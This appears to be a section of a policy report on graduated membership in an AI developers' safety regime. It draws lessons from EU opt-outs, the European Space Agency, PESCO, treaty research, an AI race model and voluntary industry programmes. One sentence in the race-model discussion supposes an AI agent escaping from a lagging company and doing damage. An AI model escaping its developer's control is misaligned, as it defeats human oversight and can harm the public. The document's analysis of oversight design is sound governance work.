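The terms for Schengen are stricter still. Norwegian and Icelandic ministers and officials discuss new border rules with their EU colleagues, but the EU adopts the rules alone. If Norway rejects one, its whole Schengen agreement ends unless the joint committee finds another solution within ninety days. Denmark, an EU member, is in a similar position because of its opt-out on justice. It has six months to decide whether to apply each new Schengen rule. If it declines, the other members may consider "appropriate measures", which could include excluding it from the Schengen area.

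The European Space Agency (ESA), which is separate from the EU, has levels of membership closer to those an AI regime might want. Its convention divides the agency's work into mandatory activities and optional programmes. Every member must fund the mandatory activities, which include the science programme and basic running costs, in proportion to its national income. Each state chooses which optional programmes to join and how much to contribute. These programmes cover fields such as launchers, Earth observation and telecommunications, and receive most of the agency's money.

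Each ESA member has one vote. A majority of all members must accept an optional programme before it can run under the agency's name, but a state that doesn't take part has no vote on matters that concern only that programme. Members must agree unanimously on the total for the mandatory part, so the least generous government can hold down the common budget, just as C could hold down a core that it had to approve. Unusually, the convention counts a state as a participant in an optional programme unless it formally declares that it is not interested, whereas a state that does nothing stays out of the EU's enhanced cooperation.

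If developers A, B and C adopted ESA's rules, C would vote on the shared incident database it helps fund. C would also have a say in whether embedded evaluation becomes part of the regime, but not in how A's evaluators work, so A could give them more access without C's permission.

An inner group can also dominate votes that everyone shares. In 2013 the EU faced this problem at the European Banking Authority, which drafts rules for banks in the whole Union. The eurozone states were about to put their large banks under a common supervisor, and Britain feared they would vote as a bloc. The members agreed that the authority's main decisions would need separate majorities among the states inside and outside the new banking union. A similar double majority would stop developers at A's level from writing core rules that suit only themselves. It would also give developers at lower levels a joint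 veto, which is a reason to use it only for rules that bind everyone.

### What became of the exemptions

Duttle and colleagues read the EU's official journal from 1958 to 2012. They found 4,456 new laws, of which 752, or 17%, exempted at least one state. Of the 58,439 individual articles, 2,052, or about 3.5%, contained an exemption. Another 17% of the laws allowed states to ask for an exemption later. Exemptions have therefore been a normal part of EU law-making, though most were narrow.

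Many exemptions also ended. The InDivEU project, which extended the record to 2020 and included the treaties, found that two thirds of all exemptions had expired, according to CORDIS's *Charting the many paths to integration with the EU*. Germany received 98 new temporary exemptions when East Germany joined the Federal Republic in 1990 and EU law began to apply there, and most of them ran out after five years. Of the thirteen states that have joined the Union since 2004, seven had adopted the euro when Winzen and Schimmelfennig wrote their study, and nine have it now.

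The third of exemptions that lasted concern major fields such as the euro, according to CORDIS. Duttle and colleagues found that exemptions from market and farming rules declined over time, while those on money, justice and home affairs rose after 1990 and stayed high, mainly because of Britain, Denmark and Ireland. Schimmelfennig and Winzen's book *Ever Looser Union?* (2020) similarly concludes that, across the whole system, most exemptions end after a few years, but those on core state powers may divide the Union permanently. Its chapter *Mapping Differentiated Integration* finds a small and stable periphery around Denmark and Britain, and no general trend towards a looser Union after accounting for growth in the Union's powers and membership.

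These figures are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about developer C than they seem. Many of the expired exemptions had an end date from the beginning, so their expiry does not make it likely that an open-ended exemption will end too. Expiry also means only that the rule now applies on paper, and the data do not cover whether governments obey it. The figures count every exemption equally, whether it frees a state from the euro or from a rule on labelling waste. The totals also depend partly on what a researcher includes. Chiocchetti (2023), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Legal Integration and Differentiation in the European Union*, adds treaties that members signed alongside EU law, and disputes or qualifies several of the accepted findings.

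On average, only 38% of the exemptions from a law were granted when it was passed. The share reached 66% after seven years and 75% after eleven. Some of the later exemptions went to states that had not yet joined when the law was passed, but drafters of a regime still can't settle every exemption at the founding. They need a procedure in which someone other than the applicant decides later requests.

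Exemptions work best for new members that are still adjusting, or at the launch of a new policy, and less well where basic values or the sharing of money are at stake, according to the project's advice as reported by CORDIS. Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023) argue that the EU's recent crises were poorly suited to exemptions because they hit policies in which members were already closely tied together. For an AI regime, this favours a generous transition for a developer that has just reached the frontier, and counts against negotiating exemptions during an incident that affects everyone.

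### How the EU's defence vanguard came to include almost everyone

The EU's defence framework has a higher level of membership that nearly every member state has joined. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 allowed states "whose military capabilities fulfil higher criteria" to form a closer group, called Permanent Structured Cooperation, or PESCO. No states used the provision for eight years. Russia's annexation of Crimea, Britain's decision to leave the EU and doubts about American protection then prompted them to use it.

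France wanted a small group of capable states that would take on demanding operations. Germany feared another division within the Union and wanted every member state to be able to join. They compromised by letting states join PESCO before they had the capabilities, as long as they promised to work towards them. Each state could also choose which joint projects to take part in. Twenty-five states launched PESCO in December 2017. Denmark joined in 2023, after 66.9% of its voters chose to end the country's opt-out from EU defence policy. Malta, which is neutral, is the only EU member outside PESCO.

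All PESCO participants accept twenty commitments, which the founding decision describes as binding. These include raising defence budgets, buying more equipment together and making forces available for missions. But some of the targets are collective, so they may not oblige any single participant to act. When critics in Ireland objected that PESCO would force up military spending, the government replied that the 2% target applied to the group as a whole and that any Irish increase would be minor.

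Reviews of compliance have been mixed. In its 2020 assessment, the Council found progress on defence budgets but asked members to do more to plan and buy together. The European Defence Agency has long had a target of spending 35% of equipment budgets on joint European purchases. By its figures, the share was 11% in 2020 and 18% in 2021. Defence budgets have since risen sharply, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a more likely cause than PESCO.

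The treaty allows participants to suspend a state that no longer meets the criteria, by a qualified majority in which that state has no vote. All 26 states that ever joined are still members. It would be awkward to expel one country for missing targets that many others have missed too. Most other decisions require unanimity among the 26, so the less ambitious participants can veto stricter commitments for the rest.

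PESCO did bring benefits. Smaller groups of contributors manage their own projects, and Canada, Norway and the United States have joined a project that makes it easier to move troops and equipment across Europe. But the upper level that France had in mind no longer exists under that name. If a regime for AI developers admitted B to A's level on a promise to accept embedded evaluators later, it would risk losing its upper level in the same way. Admission should depend on what a developer already does, and the duties should apply to each member individually.

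### The charge of second-class membership

Critics object that different levels of membership soon become a hierarchy. Alexis Tsipras, then prime minister of Greece, spoke out against a two-speed eurozone in which a core of powerful states would impose austerity on the others (Jacques Delors Institute, 2015). Winzen and Schimmelfennig's results support part of this complaint, since they found that old members used their bargaining power to withhold benefits from poorer newcomers.

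The Norwegian political theorist Erik Oddvar Eriksen makes the more basic argument that differentiation can lead to domination, because people become subject to decisions they had no part in making. Norway is the obvious case, since an official review concluded in 2012 that the country had adopted about three quarters of EU law, and that doing so without a vote was the most problematic feature of the arrangement.

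Defenders reply that most exemptions are temporary and that many of the excluded states eventually join. Schimmelfennig, as CORDIS quotes him, says that willing new members have been able to join the core "in a reasonable period". Norway also chose its position, since its voters rejected membership in 1972 and 1994. The political theorists Richard Bellamy and Sandra Kröger go further and defend differentiation as a way of treating the Union's peoples as equals. They argue that a single rule for countries with very different economies and constitutions may be less fair than several.

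The reply is convincing for a member that receives extra time at its own request. It is weaker for Bulgaria and Romania, which wanted to enter Schengen and waited about eighteen years. Norway falls in between, because it agreed to its terms but would have lost secure access to its largest market by refusing them. Whether a lower level of membership amounts to domination depends on what the member could do instead and how much the upper level's decisions affect it. A small developer that needs a regime's certificate to sell to governments would be in much the same position as Norway.

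Exemptions also do not guarantee that a member will stay. Britain had more opt-outs than any other member and still left. *How Differentiated Integration Shapes the Constraining Dissensus* (Malang and Schraff, 2023) treats this as a reason to doubt that differentiation can hold the Union together. One departure is weak evidence, however, and Denmark has moved the other way by giving up its defence opt-out. Critics also worry that one exemption will encourage the next. *Cascading opt-outs?* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2023) examines the euro and migration crises and argues that a crisis in itself is unlikely to lead to a series of opt-outs.

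### Where companies differ from states

EU members can take disagreements about exemptions to the Court of Justice. In 2011 it ruled that a Lisbon Treaty protocol obtained by Poland and Britain did not exempt them from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though many people had taken it for an opt-out. The Court can also fine governments that ignore its judgments. AI developers could agree by contract to accept an arbitrator's decisions, but a company that loses an important case can let its contract lapse. By contrast, leaving the EU took Britain more than three years of negotiation and changed most of its trade.

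EU members also share a budget, which pays for roads, water treatment and training in poorer regions. This spending helps governments that cannot yet meet a rule to do so later. ESA gives its members another reason to contribute by placing contracts with each country's industry roughly in proportion to that country's contribution. Developers have no such common fund. If C can't afford secure data centres, it has to go without them unless its rivals pay.

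A transition of five or seven years is short for a state that is rebuilding its water supply, but it would outlast several generations of AI models. By the time C's exemption expired, the systems it was meant to cover would be obsolete.

The largest difference between AI developers and European states is that developers sell competing products. Denmark takes few customers from Germany by keeping the krone, and the EU forbids enhanced cooperation that distorts competition between members. Among developers, almost any difference in duties affects competition, because extra testing reduces sales. Political scientists such as Alkuin Kölliker have explained when outsiders have reason to join a group of states, but a developer that stays outside may gain because the others have joined. Its rivals cannot easily remove that gain by agreeing to slow down, since competition law restricts such agreements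 between companies but not treaties between governments.

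## Whether admitting less committed members weakens the rules

PESCO lost its demanding upper level once almost every EU state had joined. Many political scientists would have expected this, because they believe that the more members an agreement has, the less it can require of them. They call this the trade-off between depth and breadth.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave an influential version of the argument in 1996. They measured an agreement's depth by how far its members must depart from what they would have done without it. If C already publishes a safety policy, an agreement that obliges C to publish one has no depth for C, even if C complies fully. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes an example from Downs and his coauthors, the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution. The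 plan's negotiators reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping and any means of enforcement, and pollution then increased.

Graduated participation is meant to avoid this by letting C in without reducing what A has to do. Whether it can depends on how a less committed member weakens an agreement.

### Starting with a committed few

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) examined admission standards and the order and speed with which states join. They argued that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper than those that start with many.

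*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) describes a model in which eleven states share a body of water. Each state has a preferred level of pollution, and members vote on one level that applies to all of them. Under simple majority voting, the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven states join, that is the sixth strictest state. If only the five strictest join, it is the third strictest, so the limit is much tighter. The five can admit other states later, as those states become willing to accept something close to that limit.

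Downs and colleagues actually assumed a two-thirds majority, which helps the founders further. For example, eleven states might be numbered from 1 to 11 by the tonnes of waste that each wants every member to discharge. If the first five settle on 3 tonnes and then admit the other six, raising the limit takes eight of the eleven votes. State 4 therefore has to agree, and it will reject anything above 5 because 3 is closer to what it wants. If all eleven instead begin together, each discharging 11 tonnes, the eighth vote for a limit has to come from state 8, which will reject anything below 5. The order of joining alone therefore determines whether 5 tonnes is the highest limit the eleven states could agree on or the lowest.

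This is a further reason for A and B to settle the rules before they admit C. But as Gilligan points out, a tighter limit inside the club doesn't prove the club is the better choice, because the states outside it keep polluting as before. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* also relies on the club eventually growing. In a later model, from *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, the club can grow even if the first group is small. That paper contrasts narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived with broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. Neither model includes anything like the speed of AI development, which might let C train a dangerous system while it waits for admission.

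### When members may accept different standards

Gilligan replied that the trade-off follows from the assumption that every member must meet the same standard. Suppose states 1 and 2 want to clean up a shared sea and state 3 does not. State 3 wants to keep its own pollution high but gains nothing if the other two pollute more, so relaxing their limits does not make the treaty more attractive to it. All three are better off if states 1 and 2 accept low limits and state 3 accepts a high one that is still below what it would otherwise discharge.

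A single standard can even make the strictest members less strict. In the five-state club, the limit allows states 1 and 2 to pollute more than they did before joining. Something similar happened when the European Community adopted a common external tariff. Some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken to match it, and the United States retaliated.

In Gilligan's own model, a treaty can set a different limit for each state. State i sets its pollution at xᵢ, would like to set it at zᵢ, and would like everyone else's to be zero. Its satisfaction is −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σxⱼ², where the sum is over all other states. One state, chosen at random, proposes a treaty that lists the members and a limit for each. If any invited state refuses, no treaty takes effect and another round begins. Once a treaty is in force, the members punish a member that cheats by returning to their old pollution levels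 for a while. Outsiders benefit from the cleaner water as much as members do.

In this model the proposer always invites every state. Gilligan proves that admitting another state never loosens the limits on members other than the proposer and may tighten them, with each limit measured as a share of what that member would like to pollute. The newcomer's cut gives the other members more than they needed in order to sign, so the proposer can ask them for further cuts.

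His numerical example has five states, four that each want to emit 1 unit and a fifth that wants to emit 2. Without a treaty they emit 6 in total. A treaty among the first four lowers the total to 3.465, and adding the fifth lowers it to 2.182. The fifth state's limit is lenient, at 1.34, but admitting it also cuts the limit for three of the others from 0.333 to 0.11. The fourth has the same preferences as those three but gets a limit of 0.514, evidently because it wrote the treaty.

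Two of Gilligan's assumptions fit AI developers badly. The first is that a state cannot refuse the treaty and still benefit from it. In his example, the fifth state would be better off if the other four went ahead without it, and it signs only because its refusal would stop them. C could not stop A and B by refusing.

The second is that a state outside the treaty does best to choose zᵢ however much the others pollute. Gilligan says he chose this formula partly for simplicity, and that states might respond to one another under a different one. Developers that compete for customers do respond to one another, and A may accept less oversight if C accepts very little.

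Tailoring rules to each member also has a drawback that his model omits. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives because the terms ignore differences in the burden of compliance, while separate agreements require much more negotiation. A regime with a few fixed levels is a compromise between the two, but it loses something whenever a member could do more than its level requires but not enough for the next.

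### What treaties and trade rules show

Bernauer and colleagues tested whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. They counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006, all of them open to every country, and found totals from 1 to 180. They also recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets or a procedure for settling disputes. They used a statistical model to estimate how each feature was associated with the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

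| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Treaties with specific targets attracted fewer countries, as the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership predicts, but treaties with monitoring or enforcement did not. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to gain members, particularly if they offer assistance. The Montreal Protocol, which 164 countries had ratified, has targets, monitoring and enforcement, but also a fund to help developing countries comply.

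These results support a strict AI regime less strongly than they may appear to. The coding recorded only whether a treaty had any monitoring, and Bernauer and colleagues accept that much of it may be "little more than nominal". A government that tolerates an annual report to a secretariat might still refuse an inspector who can read its internal messages. The data also cover only concluded treaties, so they omit proposals too demanding for anyone to sign. Expected membership may also have shaped the treaties, since negotiators who want most of the developing world to join have good reason to include assistance. This could account for part of the 648% figure. Bernauer and colleagues suspect that they underestimate how much specific targets deter countries.

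Their study compares different treaties, so it can't show what happens to a single agreement as it grows. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, studied that question in the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the agreement it replaced in 1995, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They estimated how much more two countries traded when both were members, and whether the effect changed as more countries joined.

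In the main estimates, GATT membership raised trade between two members by about 20% when ten countries belonged. The effect was no longer statistically significant once membership passed about sixty, around 1964. The WTO's effect was nearly 50% in 1995, with 98 members, but it had also faded by about 2005, with 148.

GATT members kept different tariffs, so by Gilligan's argument a trade-off should not have appeared. Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which gave each new member a veto over new rules. Under the GATT, even a country that had lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that veto, but any member could still block appointments to its appeals body, and the United States did so until the body could no longer hear cases. On this account, different obligations are not enough to protect A's commitments if C can veto improvements to them or block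 their enforcement. The European Space Agency prevents vetoes by non-participants by letting only participants vote on an optional programme.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the explanation. When Bearce and colleagues used a stricter estimation method, they still found a decline in the WTO's effect but no longer found one in the GATT's. Membership also grew almost every year, so the effect of having more members is hard to separate from anything else that may have made membership matter less over time, such as governments having made the easiest tariff cuts first. Bearce and Eldredge nevertheless kept the claim about both organisations in the version they published in 2024.

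Other research on trade agreements does not settle the matter. Bearce and colleagues note that the few studies comparing agreements at their founding find little sign of a trade-off between breadth and depth. But Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that there is one when a large group first negotiates an agreement, because its members want such different things. They expect no trade-off in the follow-up agreements.

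### Three developers under different rules

Whether admitting less committed members weakens the rules depends heavily on competition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A will accept at most 10 units of oversight, B at most 6 and C at most 2.

If one rule applies to all three and is set at what C will accept, each has 2 units, for a total of 6. This assumes that A does no more than the rule requires, which may be too pessimistic if A has its own reasons to be careful. If A and B form a club without C, they can agree on 6 each, but C does nothing, so the total is 12. Separate levels let each accept its own maximum, for a total of 18, which is higher than under either alternative, as Gilligan would expect.

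Now suppose that oversight reduces a developer's sales, so each developer's limit falls by half the gap between its own level and the lowest level in the market. If C is at 2, A's level x satisfies x = 10 − ½(x − 2), which gives 7.33. The same calculation gives 4.67 for B, and the total with separate levels falls from 18 to 14. The club's total also falls, to 8, because B will accept a common rule of only 4 when C is outside at 0.

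| Arrangement, with competition | A | B | C | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Club of A and B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Separate levels | 7.33 | 4.67 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Separate levels, B drops to C's | 7.33 | 2 | 2 | 11.33 | 2 |
| Separate levels, A and B drop to C's | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In this example, admitting C leads A and B to accept more oversight. If A and B had separate levels but C stayed outside at 0, A would accept only 6.67 units and B only 4. Bringing C up to 2 adds 2 units from C and 1.33 from A and B. But if C would have accepted 2 units without joining, its membership adds nothing.

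Stronger competition shrinks the advantage of separate levels but cannot reverse it. If each limit fell by twice the gap instead of half the gap, A would accept 4.67, B 3.33 and C 2. The total would be 10, still more than the 6 under one rule.

The last two rows of the table show a greater danger. The figures are the most that each developer would accept, and A and B would presumably prefer to do less. If C's level brings the same benefits as theirs, B may move down to it, which would reduce the total to 11.33. A stays at 7.33 only because the example compares it with the laxest developer in the market. If B were A's closest rival, B's move would lead A to move down too. The total would then be 6, the same as under one rule for all, even though the rulebook would still describe three levels. Separate levels are therefore worth having only if something keeps members from moving to a lower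 one.

The totals also assume that extra care by A makes up for missing care by C. For a weakest-link risk, where the least careful developer determines everyone's safety, only the last column matters. Separate levels score 2 there, the same as one rule for all. The club scores 0, so admitting C still helps, but A's extra 5.33 units do nothing to reduce this kind of risk.

Only a higher core would improve that column. If A and B helped C with its security and C then accepted 3 units, the lowest figure would rise to 3. A and B would also accept a little more, 7.67 and 5 units respectively. The regime could instead use up its bargaining power raising A from 7.33 to 8, which would increase the total but leave the lowest figure at 2.

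### When each developer's caution depends on its rivals

The rule that A gives up half the gap is arbitrary. *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, derives each developer's choice from what it stands to gain. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI system. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is worth no more to a team than a disaster.

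When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader sets its safety at the follower's level plus Δ, which is as careful as it can be while still winning. The follower can then win by being slightly less careful, so the leader has to cut its own safety by the same amount to stay ahead. This continues until the follower would have to take so much risk to win that it might as well let the leader finish. At that point the leader's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

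With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The leader would be four times as careful if it did not have to worry about the follower. If enmity fell to 0.4, the leader's safety would rise to 0.5.

Adding teams can raise the risk of disaster, because the two most capable teams are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, every team knows all of them, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is two thirds with two teams and three quarters with three.

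Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows exactly how far ahead it is can work out how much safety it can add without losing its lead, and when the lead is small it will add no more than that. Shared oversight produces this kind of information. If evaluators tell the public how close C's newest model is to A's, both companies might become less careful, so a regime may want to publish more about members' precautions than about their unreleased capabilities.

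The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose a core commitment obliges both teams to keep their safety at 0.5 or above, with the lead still 0.2 and enmity 0.8. The follower can no longer go below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 30%. If the commitment binds only the leader, the follower wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster is about 70%, hardly better than with no rule. The leader also loses the race, so a leader that foresees this will not sign unless the follower does.

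The same arithmetic limits how far apart two levels of participation can be. If the core requires 0.5, the leader can accept a higher level of up to 0.7 without losing its place. If the higher level required 0.9, the follower could overtake the leader with anything just under 0.7. A's level can require more than C's only by as much as A's lead allows, unless A gets something in return for the difference.

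Real developers don't compete for a single prize, and they sell one AI model after another while they race. In the theoretical model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality an agent that escapes from a company in third place can also do damage. The teams in the theoretical model also cannot make promises that depend on what their rivals do. Even so, the limit on the gap between levels is likely to matter most at the frontier. When the leading developers are almost equal in capability, the higher level can demand little more than the core does.

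## Free-riding by weaker members and benefits reserved for fuller ones

Developer A can accept much stricter duties than its rivals only if it gets something in return that they don't. Voluntary programmes usually offer members a better reputation. But if A, B and C all call themselves members of the same regime, outsiders may give C credit for what A does.

In an invented example, customers might pay a premium of 9 for A's level of care, 6 for B's and 2 for C's if they could tell the three apart. If they see only the word "member", they will pay each company the average, about 5.7. A loses 3.3 and C gains 3.7. If A then leaves, the average falls to 4, and B has a reason to leave too. The economist George Akerlof described the same process for used cars in 1970. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car won't pay full price for a good one, so people with good cars stop selling them.

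C gains most from the shared name, so companies like C have the strongest reason to join. Economists call this adverse selection. A company that has joined may then reduce its effort and keep the premium, which they call moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces both problems to the harm that failures by some companies often do to the whole industry.

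### Voluntary programmes without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the chemical industry rose from 40% to 58%. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company could do little for its own reputation.

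The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. When King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000, the association had not expelled any member for poor performance. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

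King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that facilities must report to the US government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally release. They counted a facility as dirty for its type if it released more than this.

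Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. But so were larger firms and firms with well-known names, which have the most to lose when the public blames the whole industry. Firms that joined after 1990 looked much like the existing members, so King and Lenox found no later influx of polluters.

They also found no sign that membership made firms clean up faster. In their main estimates, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with its own record, but that test can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. Non-members may have improved faster because the programme drew critics' attention to them. Alternatively, members may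 have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

American electricity companies set up a similar programme, the Climate Challenge, to head off laws on greenhouse gases. From 1995 each participating utility signed an agreement with the Department of Energy to limit its emissions. It chose its own target, faced no penalty for missing it and could leave at any time. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) followed 132 large utilities until 2000. Of these, 62 joined at an official ceremony in March 1995 after helping to negotiate the rules, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out.

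Early joiners reduced their emissions per unit of electricity by an estimated 14.1%, significantly more than the utilities that stayed out. Late joiners did no better than those utilities. For all participants together, the estimated reduction was 1.6%, not significantly different from that of non-participants. The two percentages come from separate statistical models and are hard to reconcile, since early joiners made up three quarters of the participants. The contrast between early and late joiners is probably more reliable than either figure.

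Late joiners had also invested less in pollution controls than both the early joiners and the utilities that never joined. But signing could still protect them from criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined. Virginia Power could have answered that complaint by signing an agreement, without reducing its emissions.

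Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the early joiners tolerated members who did little because the programme needed wide membership to survive, and because their own departure might have brought it down. Developer A could find itself in the same position. If A has told governments that shared oversight makes new laws unnecessary, it can't easily complain that C is doing nothing.

The UN Global Compact requires even less of new members. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive endorsing principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. It must report on its progress every year. The UN removes companies that fail to report, but it does not verify the reports it receives. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash studied almost 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. They found that members did worse than non-members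 on the problems that cost most to fix and improved only on more superficial ones. They attribute this to the lack of monitoring and enforcement, which lets firms benefit from the UN's reputation without changing much.

None of these studies could randomly assign companies to a programme, so all of them may have missed some difference between companies that joined and those that did not. Still, the three programmes covered different industries and had little in common except that members faced no real penalty for doing nothing. Developer C's published safety policy would fit easily into any of these programmes.

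### When outsiders check

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. To get a certificate, a facility must review its practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibilities, correct the problems it finds and pass audits by an outside body. A firm may instead declare that it meets the standard, but it doesn't get a certificate for doing so. In the early years, setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

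The standard sets no limits on emissions, and neither did Responsible Care. Even so, Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that certified facilities obeyed environmental regulations better than they would have without joining. They studied about 3,700 American facilities and tried to account for each facility's earlier record and reasons for joining. *Covenants with weak swords*, a study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others.

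Potoski and Prakash suspect that the outside audits explain the difference between this standard and the less successful programmes, though they have no direct evidence. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020) lists several studies by researchers who are less impressed by such management systems. Blackman points out in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries* that a certificate will change little if it mainly attracts firms that already meet the standard. Potoski and Prakash later found in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014) that the effect of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's own regulations are, so the American results may not hold elsewhere.

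All nine government regulators they interviewed regarded ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment, but only one of three plant managers thought it sent a message to consumers. If the same is true of AI, A's higher level may need to impress only regulators and corporate buyers, not the general public.

Responsible Care later moved towards outside checks. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's findings, the programme's defenders replied that it had a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing then described mandatory compliance and auditing as features of Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation,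 and often on third parties to check compliance.

The American nuclear industry has used both for decades. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, its staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant, watch the operators at work and give the plant a grade. INPO presents the grades to the chief executives in private and does not publish them.

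A poor grade costs money because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant. Joseph Rees, who wrote the INPO book *Hostages of Each Other*, called the Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

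Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but its members had advantages that AI developers lack. INPO had few members, and regulation limited competition between them, so one company could explain its mistakes to another without losing customers. The insurer's influence also depends on American law, which requires the companies to have cover. An insurer would have less influence over a developer that could do without a policy. Because INPO keeps its grades secret, an excellent plant gets no public credit for its grade. For customers to reward A, a regime would have to publish at least each member's level.

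### Why outsiders join some groups and not others

Audits and penalties help against members that do nothing, but they also make membership less attractive to companies outside. Alkuin Kölliker argued in *Bringing Together or Driving Apart the Union?* (2001) that whether European states that stay out of a smaller group will later want to join it depends on the kind of benefit the group produces.

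A group attracts outsiders if it can withhold its benefits from them. A state that stays out of Schengen, for example, keeps its border queues, and the area becomes more useful with every state that joins. Outsiders have little reason to join if they get the benefit anyway. When some states pay to clean a shared sea, a neighbour that pays nothing gets cleaner water too. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have the same difficulty with lobbying, since firms that never join may also benefit from it.

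In the worst case, outsiders gain at the group's expense. If a few states agree on a minimum rate of company tax, a neighbour can set a lower one and attract their companies, and members may then leave the agreement. A pact among AI developers to slow down has the same problem. If developers A and B slow down, C enjoys a somewhat safer world and also wins some of their customers. Such a pact needs to offer some other benefit that C can get only by joining.

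*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes linking trade to climate policy to discourage free-riding. Club members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. A country outside the club would still benefit from the members' emission cuts, but its exports to them would face the tariff.

Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no group that made substantial emissions cuts held together. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few percent brought in most or all of the regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. How much the club could require of its members was therefore limited by how much it could make outsiders lose. The simulations also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with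 tariffs, which is a strong assumption for large countries.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose between a strict group and a lax one in a laboratory experiment, published in 2006 as *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*. In each of 30 rounds, the 84 participants picked a group, received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into their group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In a group of four, a token in the pot gives each member 0.4 tokens, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the other three gain 1.2 between them.

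In the strict group, members could then see what each person had contributed and spend tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the other person. About a third of the participants chose this group in the first round. By the last round, more than 90% were in it and gave nearly everything they had, while contributions in the lax group had fallen to almost nothing. Participants had seen the earnings in both groups after every round. Many who had given little in the lax group began to contribute as soon as they moved to the strict one.

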